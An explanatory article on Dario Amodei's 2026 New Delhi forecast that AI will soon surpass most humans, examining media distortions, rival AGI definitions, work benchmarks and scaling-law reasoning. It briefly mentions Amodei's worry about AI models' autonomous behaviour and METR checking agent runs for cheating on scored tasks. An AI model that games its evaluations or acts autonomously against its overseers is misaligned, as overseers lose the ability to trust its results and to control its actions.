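# Dario Amodei's claim at the India AI Impact Summit that AI will soon surpass most humans

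## The speech in New Delhi and what was said

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, gave a keynote of about five minutes on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies in New Delhi. He told the audience that only "a small number of years" remained before AI models surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks. He also described the good he expects from such systems, the harm he fears and the part he would like India to play.

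### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and worked at Baidu and Google before he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He became vice president of research there and led a team that studied how AI models improve as they grow. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and several colleagues left at the end of 2020. The next year they founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

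Anthropic's main product is Claude, a series of large language models. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. An AI agent is such a model given a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and allowed to take many steps by itself. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train and run models, measured in arithmetic operations. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models with each other or with people.

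A week before the speech, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Businesses could connect their own software to Claude through an interface, buy Claude for Work for their staff, or use Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits programs. Revenue was running at $14 billion a year and had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. The company listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, raised a record $81.3 billion and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

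Amodei was therefore forecasting the progress of something he sells, in an important market. Three days before the speech, Anthropic (2026) announced its new office in Bengaluru and described India as the second-largest market for its chatbot, Claude.ai. Business Today (2026) put the country's share of worldwide use at about 5.8%, behind only the United States. India's importance as a market explains why Amodei used part of a short speech to mention an office opening and list partners, though it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

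### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The summit was the fourth in a series. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focused it largely on the dangers of the most advanced models. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. The hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 were more interested in investment and adoption, and Amodei objected. He called that meeting a "missed opportunity", according to Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns*, a repost of a news report from that week.

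The New Delhi summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, went further in the direction Paris had taken. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes and welcomes a decisive turn from AI's hazards towards spreading its benefits. The organisers billed the summit as the first in the series to be held in the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended, but hardly any came from China, where the dates fell during the New Year holiday. More than 85 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a non-binding declaration on using AI for growth and social good. Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant" to binding protection of rights.

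The summit was also partly a trade fair. Semafor's *India AI summit attracts money and rivals* (2026) lists the week's deals, including Anthropic's partnership with the Indian technology company Infosys and a $110 billion data-center plan from Reliance Industries. The most widely shared picture showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi posing on stage with the heads of the AI companies on the day of Amodei's speech. Jett and Perlo (2026) noted in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, refused to hold hands.

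### The keynote in order

Amodei spoke for 314 seconds, and the full transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026) is 769 words long. He began by thanking Modi and praising the energy of the Indian developers and companies he had met that week. He then said that advances in AI had been "absolutely staggering" in the "2.5 years" since the Bletchley Park summit (closer to two and a quarter), and that the social and ethical questions had become more urgent.

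Amodei then said his "fundamental view" is that for ten years AI has been on an exponential, a curve that grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. He described "a sort of Moore's law for intelligence", referring to the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. He said the world is now "well advanced on that curve", with only a few years to go before AI models are "surpassing the cognitive capabilities of most humans for most things".

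He then described where AI was heading as "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase he had used before. He defined it at the summit as a set of AI agents "more capable than most humans at most things" and able to "coordinate at superhuman speed". This was a milder definition than the one in his essays, where the geniuses are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields.

The entire forecast is two sentences long, fewer than a hundred words. Amodei gave no measurement of the exponential and no year for the threshold. He did not say which activities "most things" might leave out, or how anyone would know that the models had reached that point. His five-minute slot between other speakers left little room for such detail, and the keynote included very little of the reasoning he has set out at length elsewhere.

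Amodei described AI's benefits in one sentence and its risks in another. He said AI could cure diseases that have been "incurable for thousands of years", radically improve human health and lift billions of people out of poverty. He was concerned about the autonomous behaviour of AI models, their misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement, meaning people losing their work. He did not rank these dangers or say how likely any of them was.

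Roughly the last three-fifths of the speech was about India, which he said had "an absolutely central role" in both the opportunities and the risks. His first reason was that practices that began in India have often set a standard for the Global South, so a useful application there could spread. His second was that India is the world's largest democracy, which he thought made it a natural partner on the security and economic risks. He also mentioned the new office and the partnerships with companies and charities, and offered to work with the Indian government on testing models and studying their effect on jobs. He ended by saying that AI will "greatly grow the economic pie" but is arriving so fast that it may bring "a time of disruption", which companies and governments will have to manage together.

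### How far the transcripts can be trusted

Software made the transcripts in circulation, and it got several Indian names wrong. Digital Watch's transcript has "Irina Ghos" for Irina Ghose, whom Anthropic had hired to run its Indian business; "Extep" for the EkStep Foundation, a charity that builds digital infrastructure; "CARIA" for the data organisation Karya; and "CLODS" for Claude. The transcript of CNBC-TV18's video *We Have Spent 3 Decades Building Business In India* (2026) merges two education charities, Pratham and the Central Square Foundation, into a "Promethe Square Foundation". Anthropic's announcement has the correct spellings.

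People made some of the mistakes. In its video title, CNBC-TV18 credited Anthropic with three decades of building businesses in India. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and Amodei was talking about Ghose's career. Business Today printed "X-Step Foundation" in an ordinary news report.

Digital Watch, the CNBC-TV18 transcript and a transcript of ET Digital's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) agree word for word on the sentence about surpassing most humans. The sentence is slightly ungrammatical as Amodei spoke it, so some journalists tidied it. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, has "to surpass" for "surpassing", which doesn't affect the meaning. Outlook Business, in *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* (2026), moved "for most things" to the start of the following sentence. That slip changes the meaning, because the forecast no longer limits the range of tasks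 at which the models surpass most humans.

### The conversation later that morning

Amodei returned to the stage later that morning, and accounts of the day sometimes treat his two appearances as one. The second was a conversation with Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder and chairman of Infosys and the architect of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, moderated. The programme in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) lists the keynote at 10:00 and the conversation at 11:15, and Matthan opened by complimenting Amodei on his "great speech in the morning". Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) also treats the conversation as a separate event.

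In the conversation, though not in the keynote, Amodei wondered whether India's economy could grow by 20 or 25% a year, a figure he admitted "sounds absurd". He was thinking aloud, and he qualified his claims more than in the keynote, where he had stated a view. Asked why a country of geniuses would not transform society at once, he distinguished what the technology can do from how long it takes to spread, and said of the models' progress in software and biomedicine that "we're not there yet".

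In his first question, Matthan recalled Amodei saying that morning that the world was "towards the end of the exponential". Amodei had said "well advanced on that curve", which does not specify how much of the curve remains.

The conversation's transcript also garbles names, including EkStep, which the software transcribed as "XTAP". An automatic fact check on the same page then searched for a partnership between Anthropic and an "XTAP Foundation", found none and marked Amodei's remark as unsubstantiated. Anthropic does have a partnership with EkStep, which it had announced three days earlier.

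### How reports changed the claim

Amodei's sentence uses the word "most" twice, and each use limits his forecast. A model could be better than most people at drafting a contract and still be worse than a good lawyer. It could also surpass most people at most tasks and still be poor at the rest. Several reports dropped one or both limits.

The headline of Business Today's *AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence In ‘Few Years’* (2026) omits Amodei's limits on both people and tasks. "Human intelligence" would naturally include the best human minds as well as the average one. The outlet's longer report of the speech described systems "outperforming humans across most tasks", which restores the limit on tasks but not the one on people. Digital Watch's machine-written summary also omits the limit on people, though the transcript below it includes the original wording. NDTV and ET Digital kept both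 limits.

Shortened to a headline about surpassing human intelligence, the forecast in Amodei's keynote would also look like the bolder one Altman made at the same summit. Altman said that early forms of superintelligence, AI that outperforms even the most capable people, may emerge within a few years (The Core, 2026).

A more serious distortion appears in a database that researchers and officials consult. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on the speech, *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities*, is labelled "AI generated". According to the entry, Amodei warned of existential risks and potential mass unemployment, and put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 to 25% without proper regulation. In the keynote he gave no percentages and did not use the word "existential", and on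 jobs he spoke only of "displacement" and "disruption". The only percentages in his conversation with Nilekani were about economic growth.

Amodei did give the number, but on other occasions. In July 2023 he put the risk of things going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). That October, on The Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%. In September 2025 an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI leads to disaster. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, 2025, *Amodei on AI*).

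These statements do not all refer to the same outcome. Axios defines p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's wording could also cover a lasting dictatorship or a war. It is unclear how the range got into an entry about New Delhi. Most likely, a news story mentioned his older estimate as background, and the software included it in its account of the speech. The condition about regulation is harder to trace, since it appears in neither the keynote nor Axios' account of the 25% figure.

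## What "surpassing most humans at most things" means and how it can be tested

Amodei told the summit that AI models were a few years from "surpassing the cognitive capabilities of most humans for most things". Whether they have done so depends on which people and tasks are meant, and on what a model has to do to count as surpassing someone. Models had already met the loosest reading of the claim when he spoke, but at the end of 2026 they are still well short of the strictest.

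### The sentence word by word

"Cognitive capabilities" excludes physical work such as plumbing, but it could mean the separate abilities that psychologists test, such as memory and reasoning, or the tasks people use them for. A model may answer bar exam questions better than most lawyers and still be unable to run a case, which also involves noticing that a document is missing and knowing when to call the client. Someone who judges by exam questions will date the threshold years earlier than someone who judges by whole jobs.

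"Most humans" literally means more than half of everyone, which is a low bar for any skill that takes training. Most people can't write a computer program, so a mediocre programmer surpasses most humans at programming. The bar is much higher if the comparison is with people who program for a living.

The two uses of "most" also interact. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, each employing a tenth of the workforce, and a model is better than any untrained person at all ten but worse than every practitioner. The model then beats 90% of humans in each occupation, so the forecast has come true, even though nobody would get better results by handing their own work to the model.

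Testing whether AI surpasses humans at "most things" requires a list of tasks and a way of weighting them. A model could manage most kinds of task and still cover a minority of working hours, if people spend most of their time on the tasks it fails at. Benchmark designers disagree about which tasks to include. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* against choosing tasks by their share of the economy. They picked eleven fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The top model scored 12%. This doesn't show that it is worse than most humans, since a chip designer would presumably do badly on the biology tasks.

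"Surpassing" could refer to average quality or to reliability. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A person who is slightly worse at every step but notices and fixes mistakes may finish the job correctly more often.

A natural reading of "a small number of years" is two to five, which puts the threshold between early 2028 and early 2031.

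### Other published thresholds

AI with human-level ability in all areas is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use at least as loosely. In September 2026, after OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

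The definition closest to Amodei's sentence is from Google DeepMind. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate AI systems by how well they perform and how widely. Their second level, "Competent AGI", requires a system to reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The next level, "Expert", requires the 90th percentile. They compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they measure writing in English, for example, against adults who are literate and fluent in it. They rate what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to work, and Amodei seems to have meant his forecast the same way.

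Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult instead. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence built on a century of test results, and give each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. AGI means 100%, so a system has to match the adult on all ten abilities. This requirement is much stricter than Amodei's "most things". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the 2025 models fail because the definition requires them to match the adult across the full range of abilities, and theirs are uneven.

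A newer proposal from Google DeepMind is the closest to a literal test of "most humans". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculating what percentage of the sample the system beats on each of ten faculties. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems instead of reporting results for real ones, because good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) are largely missing.

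Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. His "full AGI" could do everything human minds have done, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. On 25 November 2026 he raised his own estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His colleague Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires AGI to have the full range of human abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. He still expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind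 Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, compares models with experts only on work done at a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI by that standard.

| Threshold | People compared with | What the AI has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei in New Delhi | "Most humans" | "Most things" |
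| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median adult who has the skill | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | All ten abilities |
| Median profile (Burnell and colleagues) | The median adult with secondary education | All ten faculties |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Most people | The cognitive tasks they typically do |
| AGI at a computer (Mollick) | Most human experts | Most intellectual tasks done with a computer |

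### Models against people at work

The most favourable comparison for the models is GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief, and a finished version of each. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared that version with a model's without knowing which was which. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83%. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October report by EconoTimes (2026).

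The Remote Labor Index produces very different results. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio production, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of its Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

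The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. It also had help from a second agent, which played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. American export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, but Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining ones. Stronger models have appeared since July, so the 16% score is probably out of date, but it would have to be much higher for "most" to apply.

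Both tests use professional work, and the gap between them comes mostly from what each includes. A GDPval task comes with the relevant files and requires a defined product, often a document. The freelance projects involve 72 file types, and an agent has to operate specialist software and check the result by looking or listening. The pass marks also differ, because a model can win a GDPval comparison with work that still needs fixing, as long as the expert's version is no better.

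*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of its requirements for a human employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a fail, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every output. Managers also send back human drafts, and 11 tasks from one small employer can't represent "most things". But the result held for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up, found that neither of those two models met the employee standard, nor did any of the four others tested.

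The ORGWorld benchmark simulates nine-hour workdays with changing responsibilities and company rules to follow. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Given this spread, "AI models" in Amodei's sentence can only sensibly mean the best ones.

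OSWorld tests whether an AI can operate a computer through its screen, as most office workers do all day. The original version, from 2024, has 369 tasks, and computer science students who had not seen them before completed about 72%. Amodei recalled Claude scoring "maybe 15%" when Anthropic first released its computer-use feature and 65–70% by early 2026. That March, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test, slightly above the students' score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a successor test, OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The new 72.6% is not comparable to the students' 72%, because the tasks are different.

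AI has been tested on persuasion, a social skill, against people who are much better at it than most. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). A model that outperforms specialists at persuasion surpasses most people at it under any definition of "surpassing", but persuasion is only one skill.

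### Uneven ability

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But when Epoch had it run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, although most junior researchers would have suspected the set-up first.

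Researchers call this pattern jagged. Hendrycks and colleagues find models strongest in areas that draw on vast training data, such as general knowledge and mathematics, and weakest in basic abilities such as storing new memories. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage. Mollick writes that Fable 5.2 is still uneven but no longer makes simple errors or invents facts, so its remaining gaps are harder to describe.

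With a profile like this, the overall score depends largely on the method of averaging. GPT-5's 57% is an ordinary average, so strength in mathematics makes up for missing memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead raises each of the ten scores to a power p, takes the mean, then takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further, and at p = 0 (the geometric mean) a single zero makes the whole result zero. Over a range of values of p, GPT-5 scores about 24%.

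A model could meet Amodei's standard of surpassing most humans at "most things" while failing completely at a large minority of tasks, however important they are. But in a whole job, one missing ability can spoil otherwise excellent work, which is how models can win most GDPval comparisons and still fail most freelance projects.

### Learning on the job

New employees are often of little use for the first few months, then become valuable once they have learned what the boss likes and where things go wrong. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei in early 2026 that models can't learn on the job this way, and doubted that AI would change the world hugely unless they could. Patel's video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. He said a language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript,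 but he can't help it improve as he would a person. He therefore still hires people, even for tasks that involve only text.

Amodei replied that models may not need to learn as people do. Training on a very broad range of material and tasks gives them more knowledge than any new employee has, and they generalise from it to tasks they haven't seen. They can also learn within their context, the text a model can take in at one time, which he described as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of human learning on the job. Contexts reach a million tokens (words or parts of words), which he compared to days or weeks of human reading. He thought that broad training and learning in context "may just be enough" for a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure. He also saw a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning (a single model that keeps learning as it works)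 within a year or two.

Amodei's best evidence was programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads it into its context and starts work. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs is already written down, whereas his editors' knowledge of his taste is not in any file. Amodei expected a future model to work it out by studying past interviews and edits and asking Patel and his staff questions.

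Hendrycks and colleagues had already described long contexts as a workaround that hides the lack of long-term memory. They argue that relying on long contexts is expensive, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Amodei regards making contexts longer as an engineering problem.

Two results from later in 2026 bear on the dispute. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the model must work out the goal by exploring. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, which shows an impressive ability to learn within a context. It scored 99.9% when the testing software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, but only 62.7% in the standard set-up, so it depended heavily on having its earlier reasoning available. Epoch's result is less encouraging for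 Amodei. Its staff gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the organisation's chart style, and it still produced a cluttered graph. Learning a house style from past work is a small version of what Patel's editors do. Hong and colleagues also list picking up patterns from examples among the things that models did worse.

### Which readings current models meet

The best models already surpass the median adult, trained or not, at most cognitive tasks that fit into a question or a short written assignment. They also usually match or beat experienced professionals' work on such assignments, if GDPval is a fair sample. If Amodei meant only this, his forecast has come true early.

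AI systems do not surpass most humans under the definitions that require finishing work to a professional standard with nobody checking it. They fail most freelance projects and fall short of Epoch's standard for its own employees. Fable 5.2 comes closer on simulated workdays, but it fails to complete three in ten, and a worker with that record would not seem to have surpassed most colleagues.

Some readings of the claim can't be tested yet. We lack the tests to compare AI with the median adult on all ten faculties, and Legg's minimal AGI presents much the same problem. Measuring by share of working hours would require a sample of what people do all day, including meetings, but the tests here sample tasks and projects. Learning on the job is even harder to test, because a model and a new employee would have to start the same job on the same day and an employer would have to compare them six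 months later.

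## The "Moore's law for intelligence" argument

Amodei's forecast in New Delhi extrapolated from two premises, that AI has grown exponentially for ten years and that it is already far along the curve. To conclude that AI is only a few years from surpassing most humans, he also has to assume that growth will continue at roughly its present rate until then.

Amodei's keynote left out a condition he had stated a few weeks earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote there that if exponential improvement continues, AI will overtake people at nearly every task within a few years at most. He said it was "not certain" that the improvement would continue, though he thought a decade-long record supported it.

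The date an exponential trend predicts depends as much on how far capability still has to grow as on how fast it grows. If capability doubles every seven months, a 40-fold increase takes about three years and a 40,000-fold increase takes about nine. Measuring either the remaining growth or its speed requires a unit of capability.

### Moore's law and the missing unit

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and doubling that number every two years for fifty years would give about 77 billion. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, has 80 billion. Moore's law held up well, and anyone could check it by counting the transistors on a chip.

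Intelligence has no agreed unit of measurement. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Amodei described the models to Patel as progressing from smart high school student to smart college student to doctoral and professional work, with programming already further ahead. These stages are in order, but nobody can say whether the step from college student to professional is larger than the one before it, so the sequence can't show whether growth is exponential.

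The claim can be tested only when someone picks a measure. Researchers have used the compute that goes into a model, its error in predicting text, its test scores and the length of the tasks it completes. For the same models over the same years, some of these measures change exponentially and others linearly.

### How compute becomes capability

Amodei expects steady progress because of scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. Models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. The prediction error is called loss, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a raw model can compress the information in text. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.) Loss falls as compute grows, along a curve of this form:

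L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

C is compute, and c is the error that more compute can't remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The removable error starts at a, and b determines how quickly it shrinks.

With the invented values a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 1, and compute measured in multiples of the first training run, loss starts at 2.00. Ten times the compute lowers it to 1.79, a hundred times to 1.63 and a thousand times to 1.50. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the remaining removable error. The returns diminish severely. The first tenfold increase adds nine units of compute and lowers loss by 0.21, while the third adds 900 units and lowers it by only 0.13.

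Progress over time can still be steady if the input, compute, grows exponentially. When compute grows by a factor g every year, the removable error after t years is a·g^(−bt), which shrinks by the same percentage each year. A company that increased its compute tenfold every year would cut this error by a fifth every year for as long as it could pay for the compute.

A small drop in a model's error rate can also greatly increase the length of the tasks it can finish. If a job is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 69-step job half the time. A model that gets 99.5% right will complete a 138-step job half the time. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain, so if the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, the length grows exponentially. This is only a plausible link between the scaling law and longer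 tasks, because real agents correct some of their mistakes and loss on text isn't an error rate per step.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei held a broader version of this view before today's large language models existed. He told Patel that in 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argued that clever techniques matter very little. Under this hypothesis, the seven factors that matter are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, normalisation, and conditioning. The last two keep the arithmetic stable so that a very large training run doesn't break down.

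Amodei's example of breadth is the step from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 trained on a narrow body of literary text, which he remembered as fan fiction, and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. He recalled giving it the sizes and prices of some houses. It continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact task.

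Predicting text was one objective that could scale, and reinforcement learning (RL) was another. In RL, a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Amodei says RL now scales as pretraining does, with performance log-linear in the amount of training. If ten times the training adds ten points on a mathematics contest, a hundred times adds twenty. Other companies have published such results for contests, and he says Anthropic sees them on a wide variety of tasks.

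Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for RL comparable to the one for pretraining, which researchers had checked over many orders of magnitude of compute. Outsiders therefore have to take much of this part of the argument on trust. Some figures Kaplan released suggest that RL adds a great deal. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) with almost the same pretraining loss and scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's composite index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1, which OpenAI had trained with RL to reason before answering, scored 142.5. These comparisons show gains that pretraining loss doesn't capture, but they don't show that the gains are log-linear.

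Patel also raised an objection that he attributed, with some hesitation, to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL. The objection was that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need costly practice environments to master Excel or a web browser, so companies may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to provide enough variety for the model to generalise to tasks it hasn't practised, as with GPT-2, rather than to teach every skill one by one. He admitted that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words and people don't, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

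### Better algorithms

Companies also find ways to get more from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 6 × 10^25 operations this year would take 10^25 next year. If a developer also quadrupled its compute every year, its effective compute, which is the figure to use in the scaling law, would grow about 24-fold a year.

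In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan thought public estimates had typically been too high. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

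Much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress consists of items on Amodei's own list, so that progress conflicts less than it seems to with the Big Blob hypothesis, which gives techniques little credit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for the same performance to a twelfth, and newer recipes cut it to slightly more than a quarter. Patel and Han think better model designs mattered mainly because they made huge training runs possible, since larger runs can otherwise run out of memory or become unstable. That benefit is close to Amodei's sixth and seventh factors.

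The two gains in their experiment multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold. The experiment left out RL and the companies' secret methods, and its largest runs used only 10^19 operations. Run size matters because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many improvements help little in a small run and a lot in a large one. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique saves 10% at 10^20 operations and gives a fourfold gain at 10^25. A single yearly figure for algorithmic progress therefore applies only at a particular scale, and progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

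### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in hours of human work, using a method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to complete them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.

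METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person t hours is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The model's time horizon is h, and k sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the chance of success is 50% for any k. With a horizon of four hours and k = 1, the agent should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

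The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% is a overall success rate, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, never at another third and sometimes at the rest. METR's human testers started without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or outside contractor two hours, and someone who already knew the project less time.

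*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reported the first results, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It also found signs of faster growth since 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible new doubling time at four months. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differ greatly in length. Its data start with models from 2019, so they cover about seven of the ten years that Amodei claimed.

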